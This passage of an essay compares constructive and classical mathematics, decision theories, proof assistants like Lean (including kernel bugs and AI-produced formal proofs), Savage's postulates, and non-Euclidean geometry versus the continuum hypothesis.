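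Other theorems have only weaker constructive versions. Classical mathematicians can prove that a continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 equals zero somewhere in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives two constructive replacements. One can always find a point where the function is as close to zero as one likes, and one can find an exact zero if, near every point, there are places where the function is not zero. The difficulty is that a computer works with real numbers only through approximations, and cannot always tell a tiny positive number from zero. Bishop thought it was good to have several theorems in place of one. "Meaningful distinctions deserve to be maintained" was one of his four basic principles, which Greenman (2016) quotes in *Meaningful Distinctions*.

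Constructivists accept some arguments that end in a contradiction. To prove that √2 is irrational, one assumes that it is a fraction and derives a contradiction. Constructivists accept this proof because, to them, "√2 is not a fraction" means that assuming it is one leads to a contradiction. But if someone derives a contradiction from the assumption that no number of a certain kind exists, constructivists accept only that it is impossible for there to be none, not that there is one.

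### Translating classical arithmetic

Her weaker conclusion is the key to the translation that Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen found independently in the early 1930s. It leaves "and", "not", "if" and "every" alone but rewrites two expressions:

- "A or B" becomes "A and B are not both false".
- "There is an *x* with property F" becomes "it is not the case that every *x* lacks F".

The translation also puts "not not" in front of simple equations, but this makes no difference in arithmetic, where one can check whether two numbers are equal. A statement follows from the Peano axioms in classical logic exactly when its translation follows from the same axioms in constructive logic.

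Excluded middle, for example, becomes "P and not-P are not both false". If they were both false, not-P would be both true and false. A constructivist accepts this argument. She can also salvage the proof about irrational powers. Suppose that no irrational numbers *a* and *b* make *a*^*b* rational. Then √2^√2 is irrational, because otherwise √2 and √2 would be such a pair. But then √2^√2 and √2 are such a pair, which is a contradiction. It is therefore impossible that there are no such numbers.

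Gödel concluded that intuitionistic arithmetic is "only apparently narrower" than classical arithmetic and really contains it. Brouwer's student Arend Heyting answered that "for the intuitionist, the interpretation is what is essential", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turn to Heyting’s Formalized Logic and Arithmetic*. Heyting had a point, since the constructivist still has no *a* and *b*. But the translation showed that if classical arithmetic contained a contradiction, constructive arithmetic would too, so Brouwer could not say that excluded middle made arithmetic inconsistent.

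Gödel also devised a translation that explains constructive logic to classical mathematicians by adding the phrase "it is provable that". Excluded middle becomes "either P is provable, or it is provable that P is not provable". A classical mathematician has no reason to believe that of every P, so she can see why a constructivist won't assert excluded middle.

### When the translation loses nothing

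Many theorems have the form "for every *n* there is an *m* such that …", where a calculation can check whether a given *m* works for a given *n*. One example is that for every *n* there is a prime *m* larger than *n*. Classical arithmetic proves no statements of this form that constructive arithmetic cannot also prove. Logicians already knew this when Friedman (1978), in *Classically and intuitionistically provably recursive functions*, found a much simpler argument:

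1. Take a classical proof and apply the negative translation. The result is a constructive proof of "if the existence of a suitable *m* implies a contradiction, then there is a contradiction".
2. Choose any statement A. Throughout the proof, replace "a contradiction" with A, and replace each equation E with "E or A". The only special thing constructive logic assumes about a contradiction is that everything follows from it. Everything in the new proof follows from A, so the proof is still valid.
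3. Let A be the statement "there is a suitable *m*". The conclusion is now essentially "if the existence of a suitable *m* implies that there is a suitable *m*, then there is a suitable *m*". The condition is trivially true, so there is a suitable *m*.

Selinger (1992) points out in *Friedman's A-Translation* that even a proof about primes that begins "suppose not" guarantees that a constructive proof exists. Friedman showed that such a proof in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, likewise guarantees one in a version of ZF with constructive logic. *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) uses a similar technique with a constructive proof assistant.

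The calculation that checks *m* is essential. Classical arithmetic proves that for every computer program there is a number that is 1 if the program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. A constructive proof would have to give a method for finding this number for any program. Alan Turing showed that no such method exists, so constructive arithmetic cannot prove the statement.

### Why full choice is too much

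The axiom of choice brings excluded middle back. Radu Diaconescu proved this in 1975, and Bauer gives a short version. Let P be any statement, and define two sets:

- A contains 0, and it also contains 1 if P is true.
- B contains 1, and it also contains 0 if P is true.

Neither set is empty, so AC provides a function that picks a member from each. If it picks 1 from A, P is true, because otherwise 1 would not be in A. If it picks 0 from B, P is true for the same reason. Otherwise it picks 0 from A and 1 from B. In that case P is false, because if P were true, A and B would be the same set and the function would have to pick the same member from both. So the picks show whether P is true, and this works for every P.

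For constructivists, a proof that every *x* has a suitable *y* already contains a method for finding *y*. This doesn't give them the full axiom of choice, because the method may use the description of *x* and give different answers for two descriptions of the same thing. A and B may be one set described in two ways, and nobody can tell without knowing whether P is true. Whole numbers avoid this problem because they can always be written in a standard form. Many constructivists therefore accept countable choice, which allows one pick for each whole number, and dependent choice (DC). These are enough for much of analysis.

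Some constructivists reject even countable choice, because they find infinitely many choices without a rule just as problematic when the choices can be numbered. Lebesgue had made the same point in a letter to Borel. Fred Richman found that without countable choice one can still approximate all the roots of a polynomial together, to any accuracy, but cannot always construct each root separately. In Per Martin-Löf's type theory, however, the axiom of choice is a theorem, because every set comes with a full account of what it takes to be a member.

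### How this differs from the dispute over CH

Someone who believes the continuum hypothesis and someone who denies it can agree on theorems that state it as an assumption, but they still contradict each other about whether it is true. Bishop and a classical mathematician disagree about what a proof must provide. Once they have translated each other's "or" and "there is", they need not contradict each other on any theorem, and each can keep their own standard of proof.

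Anyone can also switch standards depending on the task. A classical mathematician who needs an actual solution to an equation will look for a constructive proof, or at least a method. A constructivist who wants to know whether a search is worth starting can learn something from a classical proof.

Brouwer's own mathematics is harder to reconcile with classical mathematics, because it includes the theorem that all functions on the real numbers are continuous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intuitionism, his mathematics fundamentally contradicts classical mathematics, but its entry on constructive mathematics describes no real contradiction, because intuitionists mean something different by "function" and "real number".

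Translation did not make people agree about which mathematics is worth doing. Bishop wrote of the "inevitable day" when constructive mathematics would be the norm, and toured American universities to hasten it. Crosilla reports that he drew large audiences but made few converts. In *Schizophrenia in Contemporary Mathematics* (1973), Bishop admitted that he had failed to get the philosophical issues across. He had answered Hilbert's main objection, but he mostly offered his audiences harder proofs of theorems they already had, and the versions they had were often stronger. To see the point of the new proofs, they would have had to care about numerical meaning already.

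### Translating a recommendation

Rival decision theorists can already do each other's calculations. An EDT agent can calculate an act's CDT value from the probabilities she had before treating the act as evidence. She has to know what the act causes, but she doesn't have to believe that causation matters to rational choice. A CDT agent can calculate the EDT value by first updating the same probabilities on the act. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there can calculate that the CDT values are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two. A two-boxer can likewise calculate the EDT values, which are $990,000 and $11,000. Translating FDT is harder in some cases, because its founders left open how to suppose that a decision procedure has a different output.

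Each side can also use the other's method for some jobs, though they disagree about how a player should decide for herself. A two-boxer who watches a stranger take both boxes will bet heavily that the stranger wins $1,000, because for a spectator the choice is simply evidence about the forecast. If someone tosses a coin after the forecast and forces the player to follow it, a one-boxer will agree that the player does better when the coin dictates both boxes, since the coin is no evidence about the forecast.

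Friedman's result has a rough counterpart in decision theory, because translation loses nothing in the cases where CDT and EDT agree. The comparison fails in the disputed cases. When a constructivist translates a classical theorem that she cannot prove as it stands, she gets a weaker theorem that she can believe and use in her own proofs. When an EDT agent translates "take both boxes", she gets "CDT recommends taking both boxes". She believes this too, but it only describes a theory she rejects, so it gives her no reason to take them. Heyting's complaint that a translation misses what is essential is much more serious here, because the translation leaves out the advice.

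Decision theorists could still agree to call taking both boxes causally rational and taking one evidentially rational. But the agent cannot follow both recommendations, so she would have to ask which kind of rationality to follow, and one-boxers and two-boxers would give her different answers.

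## What proof assistants show about agreement reached with machines

Some constructive and classical mathematicians now use the same proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language and leaves no gaps for a referee to fill. If two people trust the program and still disagree after a successful check, they must disagree about the axioms, the logic or what the formal statement means.

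### How a proof assistant works

The user writes a statement in the formal language and then a proof of it. In Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, a proof is an object, and the statement specifies what kind of object is needed. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The function that swaps the two halves of a pair is therefore a proof of "if A and B, then B and A".

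Most people don't build such objects by hand. They write a script of short commands called tactics, such as "use induction" or "simplify", and the tactics build the object. Tactics are complicated programs and may contain mistakes, but the kernel still checks the finished object. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with only the minimum needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic. Someone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the tactics, or the person or AI system that wrote the script.

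The user can also ask which axioms a proof relies on, including those it uses only through other theorems. Lean's *Axioms* lists three that mathematicians use routinely:

- **Choice.** Given that a type of object has members, one can pick a member.
- **Propositional extensionality.** Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- **Quotients.** When one sorts objects into classes, related objects give the same class.

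Lean's library derives excluded middle from choice, by Diaconescu's argument, so Lean's report of the axioms a proof uses does not list it separately. An unfinished proof appears in the report as an extra axiom. Sierpiński had to work out by hand which theorems used the axiom of choice, and Lean now tracks this automatically. But the report covers only one proof, and someone may later find another proof of the same theorem that uses fewer axioms.

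The largest Lean proof so far is Claude's August 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, it took 11 days and runs to 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Hardly anyone will read all of it, but anyone can recheck it with Lean's kernel. The report lists only the three standard axioms.

### What a successful check leaves open

Kernels are programs, so they can contain bugs. Lean's developers fixed two in one week of July 2026. Either could have let a malicious program get a proof of a contradiction accepted. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of an OpenAI model, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Ramana Kumar found the second. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that an independently written kernel called nanoda did not share that bug but had a separate one, and Kumar showed that the two could be exploited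 together. The remedy, as with human referees, is to use several kernels. Lean Kernel Arena compares kernels written in many programming languages, including the typesetting language TeX.

Other false proofs pass without exploiting a flaw in the kernel. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that earned Lean's blue check marks, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). It exploited a function that extracts part of a text. If the part starts far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gives an empty result, but the compiled program returned the whole text. The proof used both results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows. This required trusting the output of compiled code, which the axiom report listed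 as a fourth axiom.

Errors in the statement are harder to detect. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives this faulty formalization of the fact that every prime above 2 is odd: "if *p* is prime and *p* = 4, then *p* is odd". The kernel accepts a proof of this because no prime equals 4, so the condition never holds. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that an audit found hundreds of defects, some of this kind, in the Lean problems that researchers use to test AI systems. In another project, on the theory of gases, a human reviewer noticed that a theorem about a class of functions was trivial because the class contained only the zero function.

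A tool called comparator gives some protection. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, someone first writes the intended statement in a file they trust, and the tool then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. Anthropic used it to confirm that Claude had proved Fermat's Last Theorem as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library. A person still has to read the trusted statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

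### Rival foundations

Proof assistants differ in the assumptions built into their kernels. *Foundations* (Avigad, 2020) sorts them into three families: set theory, simple type theory and dependent type theory. In set theory, every object is a set. In both type theories, every object has a type, such as "whole number" or "function from numbers to numbers", so the program can catch an attempt to add a number to a function. Simple type theory has only types like these, while dependent type theory also has types that depend on objects, such as the type of lists of length *n*.

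| System | Foundation | Is choice built in? | Is excluded middle built in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Dependent type theory | Yes, as a standard axiom | No, but it follows from the standard axioms |
| Rocq (formerly Coq) | Dependent type theory | No, but users can add it | No, but users can add it |
| Agda | Dependent type theory | Only in Martin-Löf's constructive form, as a theorem | No, but users can add it |
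| Cubical Agda | Cubical type theory, a dependent type theory with a different account of equality | As in Agda | No, but users can add it |
| Isabelle/HOL | Simple type theory | Yes | Yes |
| Mizar | Tarski-Grothendieck set theory, which is stronger than ZFC | Yes, as a consequence of another axiom | Yes |
| Metamath (main database) | ZFC | Yes | Yes |

The "no" entries mean only that users have to add these principles themselves. Rocq, for example, checks classical proofs once a user adds excluded middle as an axiom. Metamath can check proofs in almost any formal system, though most of its users work in the ZFC database. The logic of HOL Light, another assistant from the simple type theory family, is constructive until choice is added and classical from then on, according to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013).

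Agda and Cubical Agda, however, contradict each other. In dependent type theory, "*a* = *b*" is a statement like any other, so it can have several proofs. Agda by default accepts the uniqueness of identity proofs, the principle that any two proofs of the same equality are equal. Cubical Agda instead supports univalence, by which every way of pairing off the members of two types gives a proof that the types are equal. One can then use that proof to carry a member of the first type to its partner in the second.

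The type with two members, *true* and *false*, is enough to show the conflict. There are two ways to pair it off with itself:

1. Pair each member with itself. The resulting proof of equality carries *true* to *true*.
2. Pair each member with the other. The resulting proof carries *true* to *false*.

If identity proofs were unique, these two proofs would be equal and would carry *true* to the same place. Then *true* would equal *false*.

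Agda's *Without K* describes an option that restricts Agda so that its proofs remain compatible with univalence. In *Towards Computational UIP in Cubical Agda*, Tan, Nuyts and Devriese instead propose a version of Cubical Agda that drops univalence and adds the uniqueness of identity proofs, because the many levels of equality that univalence requires can be unwieldy. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so its identity proofs are also unique, and adding univalence would produce a contradiction. The disagreement doesn't extend to arithmetic, where two whole numbers can be equal in only one way even with univalence.

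### How strong Lean is

Mario Carneiro proved in 2019 that Lean's theory is consistent if and only if ZFC is consistent when we add, for each *n*, the axiom that there are at least *n* inaccessible cardinals. One direction came from earlier work by Benjamin Werner, who built models of set theory inside a type theory much like Lean's. Werner treated a set as a tree whose branches are its members, and counted two sets as equal if every member of each equals some member of the other. Type theory also has universes, which are types whose members are types, and more universes provide more inaccessible cardinals. For the other direction, Carneiro interpreted Lean's types as sets and used inaccessible cardinals to interpret the universes. Any particular proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals.

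Two theories can be equally consistent but prove different theorems, like ZFC and ZFC plus the claim that ZFC is inconsistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) therefore proves a more useful result, that Lean and ZFC with those inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone who accepts that set theory should therefore accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, even if they have never studied type theory. The result does not extend to the continuum hypothesis, which is about sets of real numbers.

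The choice axiom is not the main source of this strength. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that a type theory like Lean's, with excluded middle but without choice, can prove that ZF is consistent.

### The same theorems in different systems

The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk keeps a list, *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, of well-known theorems and the systems in which people have checked them. By November 2026, it showed that all 100 had been checked. Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a separate effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, wrote in the Xena post *FLT* that it was the last of the 100.

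Many of the theorems have proofs in systems with very different foundations. Euclid's theorem about primes has entries from 12 systems, and the irrationality of √2 from 13. The list also includes the theorem that ZFC cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, which people have proved in Lean, HOL Light and the set-theory version of Isabelle. Mathematicians from all three families can therefore check that the hypothesis is undecidable in ZFC, whatever they think the answer is.

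Two entries under the same heading can be different theorems. For example, one entry for the intermediate value theorem comes from C-CoRN, a library of constructive mathematics for Rocq. A constructive proof of that theorem needs an extra condition or gives only an approximate zero.

Translating proofs between systems offers more direct evidence that their foundations agree. Dedukti, a program that began at the French institute Inria, lets users describe the rules of other proof assistants in a common language. After importing a proof, they can check which rules it used and, if it used no special feature of its original system, export it to a weaker one. François Thiré used this method to translate an arithmetic library, including Fermat's little theorem, from Matita, a relative of Rocq, into systems based on simple type theory. A proof that uses excluded middle can be translated into Rocq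 only if Rocq's users add excluded middle too, so translation shows what a proof assumes but doesn't make the assumption more acceptable.

Other projects connect particular pairs of systems. *ZFLean* (2026) describes how Carneiro translated Metamath proofs into Lean by first building a model of set theory in Lean. Bresolin and Mamino note that their theorem allows automatic translation between Lean and Isabelle's set theory for the statements it covers, though someone would first have to formalize Carneiro's model in Isabelle. They also warn that a translator must match the right objects. Inside Lean, one can build a model of set theory whose "whole numbers" include one that codes a proof of a contradiction from ZFC. A translation that used these in place of Lean's ordinary numbers would turn true statements into false ones.

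Language models can translate too. *Hidden Theorems* (2026) mentions that researchers used them to translate 98% of the statements in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, into Rocq. They translated only the statements, so each still needed a proof.

### Why most AI-written proofs are in Lean

In April 2020, only 29 of the 100 theorems on Wiedijk's list had been proved in Lean, compared with 86 in HOL Light, 83 in Isabelle, 74 in Metamath, 70 in Coq and 69 in Mizar, according to Wheeler's count on Metamath's website. Lean now ranks first on the list, which orders systems by how many of the theorems have been proved in them. Mizar had reached only 71 by June 2025, by the Mizar project's own count.

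Lean's lead is clearest in AI. Slides from Lean (2026) quote an award citation that calls it "the de facto choice for AI-based systems of mathematical reasoning". Google's AlphaProof and the Chinese systems DeepSeek-Prover and Seed-Prover all write Lean. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its proof about the Navier-Stokes equations with a Lean version in September 2026. Lean was not always the obvious choice, and Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) recall in *From Solvers to Research* that GPT-f, an early language model for proofs, worked in Metamath, whose explicit proofs made it a convenient target.

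This success does not seem to be evidence that Lean has the best foundation. Lean's theory has hardly changed since 2020, so the theory cannot explain why Lean rose from 29 theorems to first place. Rocq has nearly the same theory and did not rise in the same way.

The library better explains why developers chose Lean. Mathlib and related work contain more than 270,000 theorems by over 750 contributors. Size alone doesn't explain the choice, since Archive of Formal Proofs' *Statistics* lists about 318,200 lemmas for Isabelle. But those are spread over 993 separate entries, while Mathlib's contributors maintain a single library with shared definitions, so a new project can build on nearly all of it. Developers then trained AI systems on these proofs, and the systems wrote more Lean, which gave the next developers more reason to choose it. The same slides argue that better tactics make proofs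 shorter and shorter proofs make better training data.

The foundation did matter in one respect, because Lean's developers focused on classical logic from the start, which suited most mathematicians. Yet *QED at Large* (2020) explains that Lean's type theory comes from the constructive tradition of Martin-Löf, so a constructivist could also claim some of the credit. Convenience explains the choice, and nobody had to decide which logic is correct. Donald Martin remarked that mathematicians often accept an axiom because it is standard, and the same applies here. A language model trained mostly on Lean has even less opportunity to compare the alternatives.

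AI may also make it easier to leave Lean. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), people no longer need to write Lean themselves, because AI can do it for them. AI can write for other systems too, and Claude Code produced the HOL Light proof about the continuum hypothesis on Wiedijk's list. If translation becomes easy, people will have less reason to stay with Lean just because it has the largest community.

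### Riehl's norm for machine-made proofs

In 2025 the mathematician Emily Riehl proposed a rule for mathematics that AI systems produce. In Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, an artificially generated text does not count as a proof unless it meets two conditions:

- It comes in two versions, one in ordinary language and one that formalizes all its definitions, theorems and proofs.
- A proof assistant has accepted the formal version, and human experts have vetted both versions.

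Riehl's reason was that AI-written mathematics usually looks good whether or not it contains a mistake, and one small mistake can reverse the conclusion. Human authors make mistakes too. She quoted Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who found errors in his own published work and wrote that people hardly ever check a trusted author's technical arguments in detail. She acknowledged that few mathematicians were using proof assistants and that even enthusiasts found them too hard for everyday work. AI has since removed much of that difficulty.

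Clarke-Doane reads the rule as a policy about which arguments to accept rather than an analysis of what "proof" means. This reading seems right and makes the rule easier to defend, because mathematicians can adopt it without claiming that Euclid lacked proofs.

The second condition also answers an objection to relying on formal proofs alone. DeDeo and Duede argue in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) that the existence of a formal proof does not justify an informal one, because the two must correspond. Wiles's flawed manuscript of 1993 illustrates this. A formal proof of its conclusion exists, since Fermat's Last Theorem is provable, but this doesn't repair the manuscript. Experts have to compare the two versions, but they can't check 13 million lines of Lean one by one, so they will have to concentrate on the main definitions and intermediate theorems.

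Riehl's work includes a paper with proofs in Agda, but her rule does not specify which proof assistant to use or which axioms to allow. Two mathematicians who both follow it could therefore accept theorems that depend on incompatible principles.

### Checking Savage's postulates

Proof assistants can check theorems about rational choice just as well. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in Lean. It treats the independence axiom as a condition on the agent's preferences, not as one of Lean's own axioms, so people who reject independence can still accept the theorem. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) does the same for a related group of theorems by Wakker, Debreu and Koopmans. Formalizing them showed that one proposed condition for uniqueness was false.

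In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that derives probabilities from preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken the probabilities as given. In his framework, an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world. An agent's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates if and only if there are probabilities for the states and utilities for the consequences such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

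For more than sixty years, people assumed that all seven postulates were necessary. In 2020 Lorenz Hartmann showed that the third follows from the other six. The third postulate requires the agent's ranking of consequences to stay the same whichever event they depend on, unless she ignores the event altogether. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023), in *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility*, then proved that no other postulate is redundant. They call this the first formal verification of the fact, by which they mean a full mathematical proof written by hand.

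They used the method used to show that the group axioms do not settle commutativity. For each of the six postulates, they constructed preferences that violate it but satisfy the other five. Some examples are simple. An agent who is indifferent between all acts violates only the fifth postulate, which requires her to prefer some consequence to another. An agent who cares only about what happens in one particular state violates only the sixth, a continuity condition.

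In the example for the second postulate, Savage's version of the independence axiom, an agent values bronze at 0, silver at 2 and gold at 5, but also likes predictability. She scores an act by its expected value plus the probability of its most likely prize. There are ten equally likely tickets, and she must choose between two arrangements for tickets 1 to 5. One gives silver on all five, and the other gives gold on two and bronze on three.

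| Tickets 6 to 10 give | Silver on all of 1 to 5 | Gold on two, bronze on three |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Bronze | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 |

Her choice about the first five tickets depends on what the other five give, even though those five are the same under both arrangements. The second postulate forbids this. She still satisfies the other postulates, because the bonus for predictability is too small to change her other comparisons.

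Lean could check such results indirectly. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) explains the method for a similar case from philosophy. One proves in Lean that a particular model satisfies certain axioms but violates another, rather than proving the statement "this postulate is unprovable". Savage's postulates would need six such models. The axiom report would include choice, because the examples assign a probability to every set of whole numbers, with ½ for the even numbers, ⅓ for the multiples of three and so on, and the other axioms of set theory can't prove that such an assignment exists.

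A proof assistant might not have revealed earlier that the third postulate was redundant. If someone had entered a proof that used it, the kernel would have accepted that proof without finding Hartmann's. Harju and colleagues suspect that researchers thought somebody had already checked. They also note that people usually teach the theory with finitely many consequences, where the third postulate is needed.

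### Which postulates to accept

None of this gives anyone a reason to accept the second postulate. The kernel would confirm that Savage's theorem follows from it and that the agent who likes predictability violates it, but not that she is irrational. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* asks "who reads the hypotheses?" when AI writes proofs and machines check them. In statistics, a careful reader can often test a hypothesis against the data, but readers who perfectly understand a postulate of decision theory may still disagree about it.

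Newcomb's problem adds a difficulty about formal statements. Savage's theorem assigns each state one probability, whichever act the agent chooses, so someone who wants to apply it must first decide what the states are. There are two obvious candidates:

- **The states are "the million is there" and "it is not".** Taking both boxes then has the higher expected value, as it does under CDT.
- **The states are "the forecast is right" and "it is wrong".** With a 99% chance that it is right, taking one box has the higher expected value, as it does under EDT.

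A kernel would accept both calculations. A two-boxer would reject the second formalization because the agent's choice helps cause the forecast to be right or wrong. A one-boxer would reject the first because the choice is evidence about whether the million is there. When someone points out that no prime equals 4, everyone agrees that the formal statement about odd primes was a mistake. But one-boxers and two-boxers cannot correct each other's formalizations this way, because they would have to settle their original dispute to decide which one is faithful to the problem.

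## Non-Euclidean geometry and the axioms of expected utility

Almost everyone once believed Euclid's parallel postulate, but nobody could prove it. Mathematicians stopped looking for a proof in the nineteenth century, after finding consistent geometries in which the postulate is false. The independence axiom of expected utility may be in a similar position.

### The parallel postulate

The parallel postulate, in its usual modern form, states that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any given point off that line. Euclid's other postulates are short and easy to believe, such as the postulate that we can draw a circle with any centre and radius. The parallel postulate is about lines extended indefinitely, which nobody can inspect, so mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive it from the others.

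Mathematicians who tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate kept assuming what they meant to prove. In 1665 John Wallis derived it from the assumption that every triangle has copies of the same shape in every size. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Geometry* explains that, given Euclid's other assumptions, this one is equivalent to the postulate. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri assumed that the postulate was false and looked for a contradiction. He derived a long series of theorems and stopped at one he called "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry*, his idea of that nature came from Euclidean geometry, so his argument was circular. In 1763 Georg Klügel examined many attempted proofs and found a fault in every one.

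These failures did little to weaken belief in the postulate. As late as 1837, the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton wrote that no "candid and intelligent person" could doubt what Euclid had said about parallels.

By then János Bolyai in Hungary and Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia had independently published a different geometry. They assumed that *many* lines through the point never meet the given line, and worked out what followed. In their geometry the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°, and the shortfall grows with the size of the triangle. Their formulas for triangles closely resembled those for triangles on a sphere. This suggested that the new geometry was consistent, but someone could still have found a contradiction later.

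### Beltrami's model

Eugenio Beltrami removed this doubt in 1868 by finding a model of the new geometry inside Euclid's. Take a disc without its edge, and give the geometrical terms new meanings:

- A "point" is a point inside the disc.
- A "line" is a straight chord of the disc, without its two ends.
- The "distance" between P and Q is ½ ln((AQ × PB) / (AP × QB)). Here A and B are the ends of the chord through P and Q, in the order A, P, Q, B, and AQ, PB, AP and QB are ordinary lengths.

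Distances measured this way grow without limit towards the edge. If the disc has radius 1, the "distance" from the centre is 0.55 for a point halfway to the edge, 1.47 for a point nine-tenths of the way, and 2.65 for a point 99 hundredths of the way. A "line" can therefore be extended indefinitely, as Euclid requires. With a suitable definition of angle, Euclid's other axioms hold too, but the parallel postulate fails. If we draw a chord and mark a point off it, we can draw many other chords through that point that don't cross the first one inside the disc.

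If someone derived a contradiction from the axioms of Bolyai and Lobachevsky, we could replace every term in the derivation with its meaning in the disc and get a contradiction in Euclid's geometry. The new geometry is therefore consistent if Euclid's is, so nobody can prove the parallel postulate from the other axioms unless those axioms are inconsistent.

Most mathematicians quickly accepted the new geometry as legitimate mathematics, but its consistency did not force anyone to give up Euclidean geometry. The logician Gottlob Frege agreed that one can deny the parallel postulate without contradiction. He still thought the postulate was true, because he believed Euclidean space is the only kind we can visualize.

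### Pure and physical geometry

Geometers took Euclid's axioms to be evident truths about space until the new geometries split their subject in two. Pure geometry is the study of what follows from a set of axioms, and many sets are equally legitimate. David Hilbert's axioms of 1899 leave "point" and "line" undefined, so they apply to anything that stands in the right relations. Physical geometry is the study of which system describes the space we live in. Einstein said in his 1921 lecture *Geometry and Experience* that mathematical statements are certain only as far as they do not refer to reality.

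Bolyai and Lobachevsky expected observation to settle the physical question. Lobachevsky even tried to settle it with astronomical data, but his results were inconclusive.

Henri Poincaré argued that no observation could settle whether space is Euclidean. Suppose we measure a huge triangle made of light rays and find that its angles add up to less than 180°. We can conclude that light travels in straight lines and space is non-Euclidean, or that space is Euclidean and light travels along curves. Poincaré also imagined creatures living in a disc where everything, including their measuring rods, changes size with its distance from the centre. If the sizes changed according to a suitable rule, the creatures' measurements would fit Bolyai's geometry. We would say that their space was Euclidean and that a temperature field was distorting their rods, and both accounts would be consistent. Poincaré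 concluded that the choice of a geometry is a convention, though not an arbitrary one. Experience narrows the options, and we choose the simplest of those left, which he expected to be Euclid's.

Federigo Enriques replied in 1906 that the creatures would be right to call their space non-Euclidean. He argued that we can vary heat and observe its effects, but the creatures could never vary or escape the supposed distortion, so they would be unreasonable to attribute it to a force.

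Einstein agreed with Poincaré that a geometry can be tested only together with the laws of physics. But, as the Einstein Papers' *Introduction to Volume 7* explains, he denied that this protects Euclidean geometry from refutation by experience. In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of space and time, which varies from place to place with the matter there. Poincaré had considered only geometries with the same curvature everywhere. A physicist who wanted to keep Euclid's geometry would now have to add a force that distorts light, rulers and clocks alike, whatever they are made of. Physicists preferred general relativity because its geometry and physical laws together give a simpler account of what they observe.

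### Is the continuum hypothesis similar?

Cohen's models satisfy the standard axioms of set theory but not the continuum hypothesis (CH), as Beltrami's disc satisfies Euclid's other axioms but not the parallel postulate. Pluralists such as Hamkins, who accept many universes of sets, therefore treat CH like the parallel postulate.

In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel objected that the two cases are different. One axiom of set theory lets us form a new set from the members of a set that have some property. In ZFC, a first-order theory, the property must be one that a formula can express. In the second-order version of the axioms, we can pick out any members, whether or not a formula describes them.

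A model of the second-order axioms must contain every subset of each set it contains. The countable models that Cohen started from lack almost all sets of whole numbers, so they are not models of these axioms. Zermelo showed in 1930 that two models of the second-order axioms can differ only in how far up the hierarchy of sets they extend. They all contain the same real numbers and the same sets of real numbers, so CH is either true in all of them or false in all of them, though nobody knows which.

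Second-order axioms do not settle the parallel postulate in this way. The strongest continuity axiom in geometry applies to every set of points on a line, whether or not we can describe the set. Euclid's plane and Beltrami's disc both satisfy this axiom, but the parallel postulate holds only in Euclid's plane. On Kreisel's view, then, the parallel postulate is undecided because the other axioms fit two different structures, while CH is undecided only because first-order axioms don't fully capture what we mean by "all subsets".

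Pluralists answer that Kreisel has assumed what he needed to show, because "any members whatsoever" has a definite meaning only if it is already settled which subsets exist. Two set theorists working in different universes can both prove Zermelo's theorem. One will find that the second-order axioms imply CH and the other that they imply its negation, because each uses the subsets in her own universe. So the theorem shows that CH has one answer within each universe, which pluralists accept.

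Kreisel's defenders can reply that this argument would also make it unclear what the whole numbers are, and few people think it is. The standard way to single out the whole numbers also uses a second-order axiom, that induction works for every set of numbers. Hamkins is willing to doubt that we have a clear idea of the whole numbers. Feferman was not, because he thought we understand them by counting, without needing a prior idea of all their subsets. Feferman's position seems more plausible, and on his view Kreisel's argument has no force for anyone who already finds "all subsets" unclear.

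Set theory also lacks a counterpart to physical geometry. Geometers could accept several systems and leave physicists to find out which one describes space. No known measurement provides evidence for or against the continuum hypothesis, so someone who thinks the question has a true answer has to look for it within mathematics.

### The Allais gambles

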